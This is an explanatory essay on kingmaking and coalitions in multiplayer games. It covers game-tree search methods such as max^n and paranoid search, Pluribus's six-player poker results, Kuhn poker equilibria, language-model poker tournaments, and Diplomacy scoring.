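| First fight | Survivor | Second fight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 4 | 4, with strength 1 left | against 5 | 5 |
| 3 against 5 | 5, with strength 2 left | against 4 | 4 |
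| 4 against 5 | 5, with strength 1 left | against 3 | 3 |

Whoever sits out the first fight wins. The gladiator with the first turn has to fight, so it can't win. If 3 goes first, it dies at once but still decides the winner, since attacking 4 lets 5 win and attacking 5 lets 4 win. The strongest gladiator, 5, can't win by going first either. It survives the first fight but loses the second, and its choice of first opponent only determines whether 3 or 4 kills it.

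Kingmaking happens in this game whenever the strongest gladiator is weaker than the other two combined. But with strengths of 2, 3 and 7, the strongest wins whatever anybody does.

### Spoilers, leader-bashing and swing votes

A spoiler stops another player from winning. If only two contenders remain, stopping one makes the other win, so the spoiler is also a kingmaker. With three contenders, or if the game can end in a draw, a spoiler may ruin one player's chances without deciding who wins.

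Players who attack the leader usually still hope to win. Skeleton Code Machine's *Solving the three-player problem*, an article about a chapter by the game designer Lewis Pulsipher, describes how the two trailing players in a three-player war game tend to team up against the leader. The game may then go on forever, because each new leader gets the same treatment. Leaders learn to hide how well they are doing, and a player who stays out of the fighting can win once the others have worn each other down. Pulsipher treats kingmaking as a separate problem, which he calls "petty diplomacy" because a player who expects to lose often has petty reasons for choosing whom to hurt.

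A pure kingmaker differs from a swing voter because it gets the same result from every move, so the other players have nothing to offer it within the game. A small party is a swing voter if its seats would give either of two large parties a majority. It can't lead the government, but it can ask for ministries or laws in return for its support. Its result depends on which side it joins, so the large parties can bid for it and can roughly predict what it will do.

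### Where calculation stops

The standard way to solve a game without chance or hidden information is backward induction. You start with the last decision, find the best move for the player who makes it, and treat its result as known when you consider the decision before it.

Ties cause no problem for backward induction in a two-player zero-sum game. If two moves are equally good for Bob, they are equally good for Alice, because her payoff is the negative of his. With a third player, one of Bob's equally good moves may give the win to Alice and the other to Carol. Backward induction cannot determine which move Bob will choose, so every earlier decision that depends on his choice becomes uncertain too.

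Edixhoven and Kosters (2018), in *Player preferences in N-player games*, study such positions in Clobber. In this board game, a player moves a piece onto a neighbouring piece of another player and removes it. A player who can't move misses the turn, and whoever makes the last move wins. One of their examples is a single row of six pieces, in which A, B and C stand for Alice's, Bob's and Carol's pieces:

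A B C B A C

Alice moves first, then Bob, then Carol. Alice has three possible moves, and a dash marks the square she leaves empty:

| Row after Alice's move | What Bob can do |
|---|---|
| A B C A – C | He can't win. He chooses whether Alice or Carol does. |
| – A C B A C | He can let Alice win, or leave Carol, who can't win, to choose between Alice and himself. |
| A B C B – A | He can win. |

Alice will avoid the move that lets Bob win. If she leaves the row – A C B A C, Bob will pass the decision to Carol, since that is his only chance of winning. So Alice must choose between letting Bob decide whether she or Carol wins and letting Carol decide whether she or Bob wins. All three players can calculate the game to its end, but Alice can't work out from this which of the two is more likely to favour her.

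Edixhoven and Kosters tried to settle such choices with assumptions about what players want. Their "selfish" player prefers a certain win to a possible one, and a possible win to a certain loss. Their "prudent" player also follows a rule of caution when selfishness doesn't determine the choice. Under both assumptions, Alice's two remaining moves are still incomparable.

### Two ways to search

A game program must still choose a move when several tie for the best score. In *An Algorithmic Solution of N-Person Games* (1986), Luckhardt and Irani adapted backward induction to several players with an algorithm called max^n. The program lists a score for each player at every end point and works backward, assuming that each player chooses the move with the highest score for itself. If the game is too long to search to the end, the program stops at some depth and estimates the scores.

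*Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Sturtevant and Bowling, 2006) illustrates the effect of a tie with a small game tree. Alice chooses one of three moves, and then Bob chooses between two outcomes. Each outcome gives the scores for Alice, Bob and Carol in that order.

| Alice's move | Outcomes open to Bob |
|---|---|
| Left | (1, 3, 5) or (6, 1, 3) |
| Middle | (6, 4, 0) or (3, 5, 2) |
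| Right | (6, 4, 0) or (1, 4, 5) |

After the left move, Bob takes 3 points rather than 1, and Alice gets 1. After the middle move, he takes 5 rather than 4, and Alice gets 3. After the right move, he gets 4 whatever he does, but his choice moves five points between Alice and Carol. He isn't strictly a kingmaker, because he still has a score of his own, but he is just as indifferent between his two options.

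If the program breaks the tie in Alice's favour, she should move right and expect 6. If it breaks the tie in Carol's favour, moving right gets Alice only 1, so she should choose the middle for 3. Bob's score then rises from 4 to 5, so the tie-break changes the result for all three players, including Bob, who was indifferent.

Luckhardt and Irani proved that max^n always finds a Nash equilibrium. They reasoned that each way of breaking a tie leads to one, "so it does not matter which move is selected". This is true if any equilibrium is acceptable, but players may follow different ones. Alice can follow one equilibrium to the right-hand move and get 1 because Bob follows another, just as Carol could prepare for the wrong convention in the odd-one-out game. In one of their examples, Luckhardt and Irani averaged the tied outcomes instead. Here that would make the right-hand move worth 3.5, so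 Alice would choose it over a certain 3, although she would never get 3.5.

Sturtevant proved in *Multi-Player Games* (2003) that a wrong guess about how an opponent breaks ties can cause an error of any size. Suppose Alice has two moves, and Bob is indifferent between his replies to each. Depending on how he breaks the ties, one move gives her 0 or 5 and the other gives her 0 or a million. Her real score can be arbitrarily far from the one max^n calculates, because we can replace the million with any number.

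Paranoid search avoids the guess by assuming that all the other players have joined forces against the searching player. *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant and Korf, 2000) introduced this as a reduction to a two-player game. In the small tree, a hostile Bob would hold Alice to 1 after the left or right move and to 3 after the middle move, so she chooses the middle. If the program can search to the end of the game, she is guaranteed at least the value it finds, which here is 3.

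The drawback of this safety is that a paranoid program guards against sacrifices that nobody would make. Sturtevant gives an example from Hearts, a card game in which points are penalties and the queen of spades counts 13. In one hand, normal play would give Carol 19 points and Alice none. Alice can take 6 points only if Bob takes 13 himself to spare Carol. A paranoid program playing for Alice would still choose a different hand in which she was certain to take 5.

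Paranoid search treats all rivals as one opponent, which lets a program use alpha-beta pruning to skip moves that can't affect the result. This makes the search more efficient whether or not the rivals are really hostile. Suppose a program looks six moves ahead in a three-player game with 20 moves in every position. A full search examines 64 million end positions, while paranoid search in the best case needs on the order of 160,000. In Sergeant Major, a three-player card game, Sturtevant and Korf found that reducing the game to two sides was three times as efficient as the best pruning method they tested without that reduction.

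A paranoid program may therefore win because it searches further ahead, not because it judges its rivals better. The results are also mixed. *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2021) lists earlier comparisons in which paranoid search did better than max^n in four-player chess, but max^n did better in three-player Chinese checkers when both methods guided a search based on random sampling.

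Cohen-Solal (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games*, still counts tie-breaking among the basic difficulties of multiplayer search. He presents a new version of max^n that extends the most promising line of play first, and reports that it did better on average than older methods in tests on eight games. All its opponents were standard max^n programs, so the tests don't show how it would do against players that choose moves differently. When two moves have the same value, the basic version of the new algorithm chooses the one the search has tried more often, and this rule could decide who wins when the player using it no longer can.

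### Learning how a rival breaks ties

Sturtevant describes the end of a Hearts hand in which one player's choice doesn't affect his own score but decides which opponent takes 13 penalty points. Alice holds the ace of spades and the three of clubs, Bob holds the king and queen of spades, and Carol has two clubs. If Alice leads her ace, Bob can drop the queen on it and give her the points, or play the king and let Carol take the queen on the next trick. According to Sturtevant, good players often break this kind of tie by saving the queen for whoever has the best score, so Alice should worry if she is ahead. She can avoid that risk by leading the three of clubs, which leaves Carol with the queen whatever Bob does.

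When no such safe move exists, a program needs some idea of what its rivals want. Sturtevant and Bowling tested the effect of wrong assumptions about rivals in a three-player version of Spades, played with all cards visible. Players bid how many tricks they will take, and extra tricks eventually bring a penalty. One type of program took as many tricks as it could, while the other tried to avoid extra ones, which is the better policy. When each type had a correct model of the other, the type that avoided extra tricks won 74.7 per cent of 600 games. When each assumed that its rivals shared its own aims, that type won only 44.0 per cent, less than the 50 per cent expected if the two types were equally good.

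Sturtevant and Bowling's remedy is to make fewer assumptions. Their algorithm, soft-max^n, keeps every outcome that a rival might plausibly choose and leaves the decision to the player at the top of the tree. When the better type assumed only that rivals wanted to make their bids, it now won 53.5 per cent against the same mistaken opponents. These games measure the harm from misjudging preferences in general, and tie-breaking is only part of that. The algorithm still needs a rule for weighing the outcomes, and Sturtevant and Bowling used a plain average, though they admit that nothing suggests they are equally likely.

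A rival that has behaved normally so far may still be a spoiler, and watching it play is of limited help because any choice between equally good moves could be a preference or just a habit. Sturtevant and Bowling added a third type of program that tried first to make its own bid and then to make as many rivals as possible miss theirs. Over 900 hands, an observing program ruled out the other two types 106 and 103 times, but this one only 51 times.

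### The three-way duel

A weak player who still has a chance can also decide who wins. In a three-way duel, Alice, Bob and Carol take turns firing one shot, in that order, until only one is alive. Alice hits her target one time in three, Bob two times in three, and Carol always. They all know this, care only about surviving, and may miss on purpose.

If all three are alive on Carol's turn, she shoots Bob, because Alice is less likely than Bob to hit her with the next shot. Bob can foresee that he is certain to die if Carol gets her turn, so he shoots at her.

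Alice's best move is to fire into the air. If she kills Bob, Carol kills her. If she kills Carol, Bob gets the first shot in a duel with her. If she misses, the other two fight and she has the first shot at the survivor.

Let p be Alice's chance in a duel with Bob when she fires first. She wins at once with probability ⅓. Otherwise both must miss before she is back where she started, so

p = ⅓ + ⅔ × ⅓ × p, which gives p = 3/7.

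After Alice's deliberate miss, Bob kills Carol with probability ⅔ and then faces Alice. With probability ⅓ he misses, Carol kills him, and Alice has one shot at Carol. The chances of survival are

- Alice: ⅔ × 3/7 + ⅓ × ⅓ = 25/63, or about 40 per cent
- Bob: ⅔ × 4/7 = 24/63, or about 38 per cent
- Carol: ⅓ × ⅔ = 14/63, or about 22 per cent.

The less accurate a player is, the better their chance of winning. If Alice actually tried to hit Carol with her first shot, her chance would fall to about 31 per cent. No player is ever indifferent between their options, so backward induction determines what each of them does throughout the game.

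Carol's skill harms her because it makes her Bob's only sensible target. But if she fired first, she would kill Bob and survive with probability ⅔, so the strongest of three players doesn't always fare worst.

Carol and Bob could both do better if they could trust each other. Suppose that after Alice misses, Carol promises to shoot Alice if Bob holds his fire. If Carol keeps her word, Bob then gets the first shot at her, so he survives with probability ⅔ and she survives with probability ⅓. But when Carol's turn comes, she can raise her chance to ⅔ by shooting Bob instead. Bob knows this, so unless her promise is binding, he has to shoot at her.

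### Threats to kingmake

In the small search tree, Bob gets 4 if Alice moves right and 5 if she moves to the middle. He can gain by announcing that he will answer the right-hand move with the outcome that favours Carol. If Alice believes him, she moves to the middle. She should do so if she thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that he means it, because the right-hand move is then worth less than 3 to her on average.

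Many threats are not credible because carrying them out would hurt the player who made them. Carrying out Bob's threat would neither hurt nor help him, so either choice can be part of an equilibrium.

A losing player can use such a threat to demand a draw. Suppose Alice is about to win, and Carol, who can't win, can stop her only by letting Bob win. A win is worth 1, a three-way draw ⅓ to each player, and a loss 0. Carol proposes a draw. She says she will let Bob win if he agrees and Alice refuses, but will let Alice win if Bob refuses. Bob should agree whatever Alice does. If Alice sees this and believes Carol, she should agree too. Carol then gets ⅓ instead of 0 by threatening to make a choice that doesn't affect her own payoff.

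A slight preference can decide whether such a threat works. Carol's threat is credible if she would slightly enjoy punishing Alice, but empty if she slightly prefers Alice to Bob. Grudges therefore give a losing player some power. They can also protect players before anybody has lost, because anyone who attacks Carol early risks her handing the win to a rival later. This can bring a game to a standstill. Skeleton Code Machine's *Is kingmaking a problem to be solved?* quotes a warning from the RPG.net wiki that players may become reluctant to attack each other for fear of revenge.

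If the same players will meet again, the kingmaker is no longer indifferent, because carrying out or abandoning a threat in this game affects whether the others believe the next one. The contenders can also offer favours in later games. If payments were allowed and enforceable, Alice and Bob would bid for Carol's choice until one of them had offered her nearly the whole prize. In a single game without enforcement, the winner has no reason to pay afterwards, and a kingmaker who is paid beforehand has no reason to keep the bargain.

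Points for second place are a common remedy, because a player who can't win then still has something to lose. They work for only one of the three gladiators. If gladiator 4 has the first turn, it finishes second by attacking 3 and third by attacking 5, so it will attack 3 and can no longer credibly threaten 5. But gladiator 3 finishes third whichever opponent it attacks, and gladiator 5 finishes second whichever it attacks, so both are still kingmakers.

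Scoring by rank can also give players a new reason to decide who wins, which is one reason scoring rules matter in Diplomacy. The Thoughtful Gamer's *Losing Propositions Kingmaking As A Design Challenge* points out that a player trying to improve their rank may attack whoever is in second place, letting the leader win. The attacker has an understandable motive, but the second-place player has still lost because of a third player's choice.

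### Whether kingmaking is a flaw

Most designers try to keep kingmaking out of their games. The usual complaint is that a losing player, perhaps the worst at the table, picks the winner from two who played better. The loser may choose because of a friendship or quarrel unrelated to the game. The Thoughtful Gamer adds that kingmaking is especially unsatisfying after four or five hours of play.

Cole Wehrle, who designed the war game *Root*, has defended kingmaking in a talk that Skeleton Code Machine recounts. When people say that *Root* has a kingmaking problem, he replies that "it is the kingmaking problem". In his view, a game is a way for players to deal with one another, and kingmaking allows for stories about alliances, betrayal and revenge. Some games build it into the rules. In the television contest *Survivor*, a jury of eliminated contestants chooses the winner, and some games that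 researchers set for language models use similar votes.

The two sides disagree mainly about which skills should decide a game. Those who think only play on the board should count see a result that depends on a loser's feelings as a defect. Others think handling the other players is part of the skill. In their view, the kingmaker is judging how the contenders treated everyone, and a contender who made needless enemies has played badly. The Thoughtful Gamer partly accepts this second view, and describes the board game *Kemet* as a contest in manipulating kingmaking to one's own advantage.

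Wehrle's defence is strongest when the kingmaker can judge earlier play. In the gladiator game, the first player chooses a winner before anybody has done anything, so the choice can reward neither skill nor good treatment. Official *Catan* tournament rules forbid players to hand somebody else the win on purpose, but such a ban doesn't help in the gladiator game, because every move the first gladiator can make gives somebody the win.

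Designers have had more success with hiding the score. The Thoughtful Gamer compares two long games of conquest, *Eclipse* and *Dominant Species*. In *Eclipse*, players can add up the points before the last turns and see who has lost. In *Dominant Species*, many points come at the end and are hard to predict, so a player who has already lost may still be trying to win. This removes the indifference only while players can't calculate the result, so a program that could calculate that it had lost would be a kingmaker again.

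Other games remove players who have no chance of winning, or give them a new reason to compete. In *Ankh*, the two players in last place merge into one side. In a cash game of poker, players who have lost all their chips can't act until they buy more, so everyone with a decision to make has money at stake.

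## Multiplayer poker and the Pluribus program

The money at stake prevents most deliberate kingmaking in poker cash games, but players can still gain by forming coalitions. In 2019, Pluribus nevertheless beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It had learned its strategy by playing against copies of itself and never adapted it to its opponents.

In hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in three stages. Players bet in rounds, one before the first stage and one after each stage. A player can fold and give up the hand, call by matching the current bet, or raise it. "No-limit" means that a player may bet everything they have. Two players must place bets called blinds before they see their cards, and the larger one, the big blind, is the usual unit for measuring results.

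### Learning by regret

Pluribus first computed a strategy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. The method was a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, a type of self-play in which the program keeps a running score for every action at every decision. The score, called regret, measures how much better the program would have done by always choosing that action than by following its strategy at the time. After each round of play, or iteration, the program adds the new regret to the old:

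new regret = old regret + (result of the action − average result of the current strategy).

In the standard version, the program then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret and drops actions whose regret is zero or negative. Suppose it starts by folding, calling and raising equally often, and that folding would lose 100 chips, calling would win 50 and raising would win 200. The average result is a win of 50 chips, so only raising has positive regret, and the program always raises in the next iteration. But the copies have learned to respond, and raising now loses 250 chips.

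| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from the first iteration | −150 | 0 | +150 |
| Regret from the second iteration | +150 | +300 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 300 | 150 |
| Probability in the third iteration | 0 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

The word "counterfactual" refers to the actions the program didn't take. The program can calculate what those actions would have led to because it has access to the strategies of all the copies.

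In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies used during training approaches a Nash equilibrium. With more players, the algorithm guarantees only that Pluribus's average result in training approaches that of the best single strategy it could have chosen in hindsight. This guarantee covers only play against the copies of itself it trained with, and new opponents may play differently.

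Hold'em has too many situations to handle one by one, so Pluribus simplifies the game. It considers between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision, since a bet of $201 is hardly different from one of $200. It also groups similar hands, such as a nine-high and a ten-high straight, and treats them alike when it plans for later betting rounds. Early in training, it gives the regret from iteration T a weight of T, so its first random attempts soon have little effect. After 100 iterations, the first iteration accounts for 1/5,050 of the total weight, compared with 1/100 under equal weighting.

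The whole computation took eight days on one 64-core server. Brown and Sandholm estimate that it would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

### Searching during play

Pluribus uses the blueprint mainly in the first betting round. After that it searches for a better strategy for the situation it is in.

Chess programs look some moves ahead and estimate the value of each position. This method fails in poker because the value of a position depends on how the program would have played its other possible hands. Brown and Sandholm explain the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which Alice chooses first, in secret. If she assumes that Bob will play each option equally often, all three of her choices seem to be worth zero. She may then decide to play rock every time, but Bob could switch to paper and win.

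When Pluribus's search reaches its depth limit, it lets each player still in the hand choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it, each adjusted to favor folding, calling or raising. A plan that depends on opponents playing a particular way scores badly, because they can switch to a strategy that exploits it. Before playing its actual hand, the program also works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, since opponents would soon learn to fold if it bet only with strong cards.

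In this search, each player picks a continuation for their own benefit. The opponents' play is therefore not fixed, and they do not act as a united enemy, as they do in the paranoid search described earlier. The search took between 1 and 33 seconds on two ordinary processors, and Pluribus played about twice as fast as professionals.

### The two experiments

Brown and Sandholm tested a single copy of Pluribus against five professionals, chosen each day from a pool of 13. In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played alone against five copies. All of the professionals had won more than $1 million at poker.

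| | One Pluribus, five professionals | Five copies, one professional |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 10,000 over 12 days | 5,000 for each of two players |
| Pluribus's win rate, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | 48 | 32 |
| Standard error | 25 | 15 |
| p-value, one-tailed | 0.028 | 0.014 |

A win rate of 48, or 480 big blinds over the 10,000 hands, is very high against players of this standard. Both figures include a statistical correction that removes part of the luck of the cards. Without it, 10,000 hands would have been too few for a reliable result.

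The standard errors are still large. In the first experiment, a range of two standard errors around the result runs from just below zero to almost 100, so the size of Pluribus's advantage is much less certain than its existence. The p-values are also for a one-tailed test, which tests only whether the program wins. A two-tailed test of the first result would give about 0.055. Against the five copies, Elias lost 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 22, p = 0.033), but Ferguson's loss of 25 (standard error 20, p = 0.107) could easily have been bad luck. The case for Pluribus depends on both experiments having favored it.

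The five copies of Pluribus could not deliberately collude against Elias, because the program never adapts its strategy and has no information about who its opponents are. The copies did share a style of play from their training, and in the odd-one-out game a shared convention is enough to hurt a newcomer who doesn't follow it. This can't fully explain the wins, since Pluribus also won in the first experiment, where it was the only player trained that way.

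Neither experiment shows what would happen if the other players teamed up against Pluribus. The professionals played under aliases, did not know who else was taking part, and were paid more for better individual results. They had nothing like Alice and Bob's secret coin.

Brown and Sandholm write that their goal was a program that consistently beats people in practice, regardless of how its strategy would be classified in game theory. They didn't claim to have solved six-player poker. Their algorithms were not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and as the Lemonade Stand game shows, even an exact equilibrium strategy might not have been worth playing. They conclude that self-play with search can produce superhuman play in some large multiplayer games, but they don't specify which games.

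"Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker" notes that people learned to beat the programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 after more practice, perhaps because those programs were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Pluribus has no such guarantee either, and twelve days of play may not have been long enough for anyone to find its weaknesses.

### Moving winnings from one player to another

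Three-player Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, shows what can go wrong for a careful player even when nobody colludes. The deck has four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The players act in turn and may bet one more chip, and the others must then match the bet or fold. The highest card among the remaining players wins the pot.

Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, work out a whole family of Nash equilibria for this game. In all of them, the first player starts by checking, which means passing without a bet. The second player then bets with a weak card, a 1 or a 2, with some small probability. The larger of its probabilities for those two cards is called β and can be anything from 0 to ¼. With 24 equally likely deals, the average results per hand in chips are

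- first player: −(½ + β)/24
- second player: −½/24
- third player: (1 + β)/24.

The second player's own result does not depend on β. By raising β, it moves β/24 of a chip per hand from the first player to the third, and all three players remain in equilibrium. Over 1,000 hands, the average totals are:

| | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | −20.8 | −20.8 | +41.7 |
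| β = ¼ | −31.3 | −20.8 | +52.1 |

The most that the second player can transfer is therefore about 10.4 chips per 1,000 hands, which increases the first player's loss by half.

In the simplest of these equilibria, the second player never bets with a 1 or a 3, but bets with a 2 with probability β and with a 4 with probability 2β. For each card it holds, there are six ways to deal cards to the other two players. Over those six deals, the second player loses 6 chips with a 2 and wins 13 with a 4, whether it bets or checks. But betting with the 2 moves one chip over the six deals from the third player to the first, while betting with the 4 moves one chip from the first to the third. Because the second player bets twice as often with the 4, the first player loses β chips on balance over all 24 deals. The second player also has to call a little more often with a 3 to give the third player no reason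 to change strategy.

The second player is indifferent in the same way as a kingmaker, although it hasn't lost the game. Szafron and colleagues point out that such transfers can be unintentional. They found the family of equilibria by running a form of counterfactual regret minimisation from different random starting points and comparing the solutions, so the starting point of a training run can affect how much one opponent loses to another.

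The second player's choice of strategy can also affect its own results. Suppose it chooses a strategy from one part of the family, bluffing with the 1 a quarter of the time and never with the 2, while the third player follows an equilibrium from another part. The second player then loses 31.3 chips per 1,000 hands instead of 20.8, and the first player loses only 20.8. The second player can prevent this by bluffing equally often with both cards, but only if the other two players also use strategies from the family.

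### Why self-play worked in poker

Several features of hold'em probably helped Pluribus. Good players fold most of their starting hands, so typically only two players are left by the time the bets become large. They are then playing something close to a two-player zero-sum game over the money in the pot, and in such a game equilibrium strategies chosen independently by each player still form an equilibrium. Players also can't negotiate during a hand, and the rules forbid collusion, so a program trained only with copies of itself is less likely to lose much to a partnership or an unfamiliar convention.

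MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give a more exact version of this idea. A polymatrix game splits into separate two-player games, one for each pair of players. Each player uses one strategy against all opponents, and their payoff is the sum of the results. If Carol plays such a game with Alice and Bob, the harm Alice can do her doesn't depend on what Bob does, so a secret coin would not help the pair.

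The odd-one-out game doesn't split this way. Suppose Carol shows heads. She gets 0 if the other two both show heads, −2 if they both show tails, and 1 in each of the two cases where they differ. If her payoff were the sum of a part that depends on Alice and a part that depends on Bob, her payoffs in the two matching cases would have the same total as her payoffs in the two mixed cases. The totals are −2 and 2, so any polymatrix game that replaces this one must get Carol's payoff wrong by at least 1 in at least one of the four cases.

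Carol can be unsafe even in a game that splits exactly into two-player games. In one of MacQueen and Wright's examples, Alice and Bob can each attack Carol or each other, while Carol can defend herself or relax. An attack on a relaxed Carol takes 1 from her. If Alice attacks Carol while Bob attacks Alice, Alice wins 1 from Carol and loses 1 to Bob. Alice and Bob attacking each other while Carol relaxes is an equilibrium, since neither of them gains by switching to Carol alone. If both switch, she loses 2. Relaxing protected Carol only while Alice and Bob attacked each other, and it was a poor strategy in each of her two-player games taken separately.

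The guarantee therefore has two conditions. Let δ be the largest error we make by replacing the real payoffs with those of a polymatrix game, and γ the most that any player could gain by changing strategy in one of its two-player games. With n players, a strategy learned by regret minimisation in self-play can then do worse against new opponents than it did in training by at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

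The proof assumes that the new opponents choose their strategies independently.

Hold'em is too large to calculate δ and γ, so MacQueen and Wright measured them in Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards and two betting rounds. They trained three-player strategies from many random starting points and looked for a polymatrix game that fitted those strategies' play. On average δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which implies a possible loss of about 0.026 per hand. When strategies from different training runs played each other, their actual losses averaged less than half that. Both numbers were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players depend on shared conventions, so the test does distinguish a game where strategies learned through self-play work well with unfamiliar players from one where they don't.

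They measured only the part of the game that trained strategies visit, and another of their examples shows why this matters. One player holds a bad card and stays in against two players with good cards. This player wins only if both of the others fold, so the effect of one fold depends on the other, and the payoffs don't split by pairs. But nobody should fold a good card in this game. If we leave out those mistakes, the remaining payoffs split exactly by pairs.

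MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good hold'em players also stay in a part of the game that is close to a polymatrix game. This fits Pluribus's results, but the Leduc figures apply only to opponents trained by the same method, and nobody has shown that folding makes them small. Colluders would also have reason to leave that part of the game. Two partners who tell each other their cards might fold good hands or raise with bad ones to trap a third player, and the measurements don't cover such play. Self-play has had less success in Diplomacy, where a program trained that way did well against copies of itself but poorly against players who behaved like people.

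### Language models at the poker table

General-purpose language models have since played multiplayer poker without special training. In 2025 the developer Max Pavlov organised PokerBattle, in which nine models played no-limit hold'em for five days. According to van der Hoeven, in *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table*, they played at four nine-seat tables in parallel, with blinds of $10 and $20 and a bankroll of $100,000 in play money each. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* lists the three largest profits:

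- OpenAI's o3: $36,691
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5: $33,641
- xAI's Grok: $28,796.

Meta's Llama 4 lost its whole bankroll. It played more than 60 per cent of its hands and seldom folded. The other models adjusted by trying to get into pots with it, which also drew them into large pots against each other. Targeting Llama required no agreement among them, because each had its own incentive to do it. The three profits above total $99,128, close to the $100,000 Llama lost. The ranking may therefore reflect which models happened to be in the hand when Llama lost its chips as much as which models played best.

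PokerBattle's results show that Llama 4 played badly, but the tournament had too few hands to rank leading models such as o3, Claude and Grok. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* gives the number as 3,799. The poker player Victoria Livschitz, whose analysis van der Hoeven reports, considers this too few for firm conclusions about playing strength. Pluribus's results allow a rough estimate of the shortfall. The gap between o3 and Claude was about 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand. After the correction for luck, Pluribus had a standard error of 25 thousandths over 10,000 hands, which would become about 40 over 3,799 hands, as large as the gap itself. Raw chip counts are much noisier. Even with the correction, it would take some 60,000 hands to reduce the error to a quarter of the gap.

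Van der Hoeven describes language models making sound choices before the shared cards appear, then making frequent mistakes, such as misreading the board or even their own hands. Many apparent bluffs happened because a model had misread its hand as stronger than it was. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* similarly finds that language models fail to compete with traditional poker algorithms and that their actions often don't follow from their stated reasoning.

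Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) had 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables and controlled for luck more carefully. In its main series of games, ten models played each of ten sets of shuffled cards under ten seating plans. Single games proved unreliable, since a model that came first in one seating went out early in another. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating, 1131.8, but was only slightly ahead of much cheaper models. New entrants played at least 50 games of 100 hands each, not many more hands than in PokerBattle. The ratings are more reliable than the result of one tournament, but small differences between them mean little.

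A much larger multiplayer event followed in June 2026, when the company dev.fun opened a six-player tournament to anyone's AI agents. The company reported more than 30,000 registered agents and 1.2 million hands in the first week (dev.fun, 2026). Even if every seat was filled, each agent played at most 240 hands on average. The agents could also use different tools, including poker solvers, so a good result may not reflect the ability of the underlying language model. Unless the organisers prevented it, a builder running several agents could have seated them at the same table as a coalition.

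Even over many hands, a model's ranking depends on what is measured. In *Poker Arena*, a separate project with a similar name, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) ran seven models through 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in chips and finished first 14 times, but ranked fifth on an average of nine measures of skill, such as how well it sized its bets.

The test with the most hands per model had only two players at the table. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had each of ten models play 180,000 hands, and dealt every sequence of cards twice with the seats swapped. They argue that a few thousand hands are far too few in a game with so much luck. Using two players also removes the influence of a weak third player like Llama 4, but it means coalitions can't form.

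## Diplomacy without negotiation

Players rarely win the board game Diplomacy without a partnership, which poker forbids. Each of the seven players controls a European power of the early twentieth century. In full-press Diplomacy, they negotiate in private between moves. In no-press Diplomacy, they can't send messages, so they can form alliances only through their moves. Researchers worked on no-press Diplomacy first because it has the shifting alliances of the full game but doesn't require an AI to use language.

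### Orders and support

The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain a supply centre. Each power starts with three or four centres and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre. Once a year, each power takes control of any centre its units occupy. The powers then build or disband units to match the number of centres they control. A power that controls 18 centres, a majority, wins.

On each turn, all players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal the orders together. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and fleets can also carry armies across water. The game has no dice and all units are equally strong, so a lone unit can't drive another out of a province.

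Suppose a French army in Paris tries to take Burgundy from a German army. Without help, the attack is one against one and neither army moves. If a second army in Marseille supports the attack, it is two against one, and the German army must retreat or leave the board. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) uses the same provinces to explain which armies can help. The army in Marseille can support the attack because it could move into Burgundy itself.

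Germany has two ways to save its army. A German army in Munich can support the one in Burgundy, which makes it two against two, and the attack fails. Alternatively, another unit, such as an Italian army in Piedmont, can attack Marseille. A unit under attack can't give support, so the attack from Paris is again one against one and fails.

An Italian army in Marseille can give the same support as a French one, so the two powers together can dislodge a defender that neither could dislodge alone. But their orders must match exactly. If Italy supports a move from Paris to Burgundy and France sends the Paris army elsewhere, the support is wasted.

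Players also use orders as signals. A player can propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit without being asked. Some versions of the game accept impossible orders, which players use as messages. In one example from Paquette and colleagues, Russia orders its army in St Petersburg to support an English army moving from Paris to London. The order has no effect on the board, but Russia may be using it to tell France to attack England.

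### What a draw is worth

The game can also end in a draw if all the surviving players agree. About 60 per cent of the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected ended this way, and a common reason is that the other players join forces to stop a leader. How much they gain from this depends on the scoring. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, describe the two most common systems. Draw-size scoring divides the win equally among the survivors. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a player with C centres receives

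C² ÷ (the sum of all players' squared centres).

An outright winner takes everything under both systems. Suppose three players are left, and Alice has 16 centres, Bob 10 and Carol 8. Their scores in per cent would be:

| Result | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice wins | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw, draw-size scoring | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Draw, sum of squares | 61.0 | 23.8 | 15.2 |
| The same, after Carol takes two centres from Alice | 49.5 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
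| The same, after Carol takes two centres from Bob | 61.0 | 15.2 | 23.8 |

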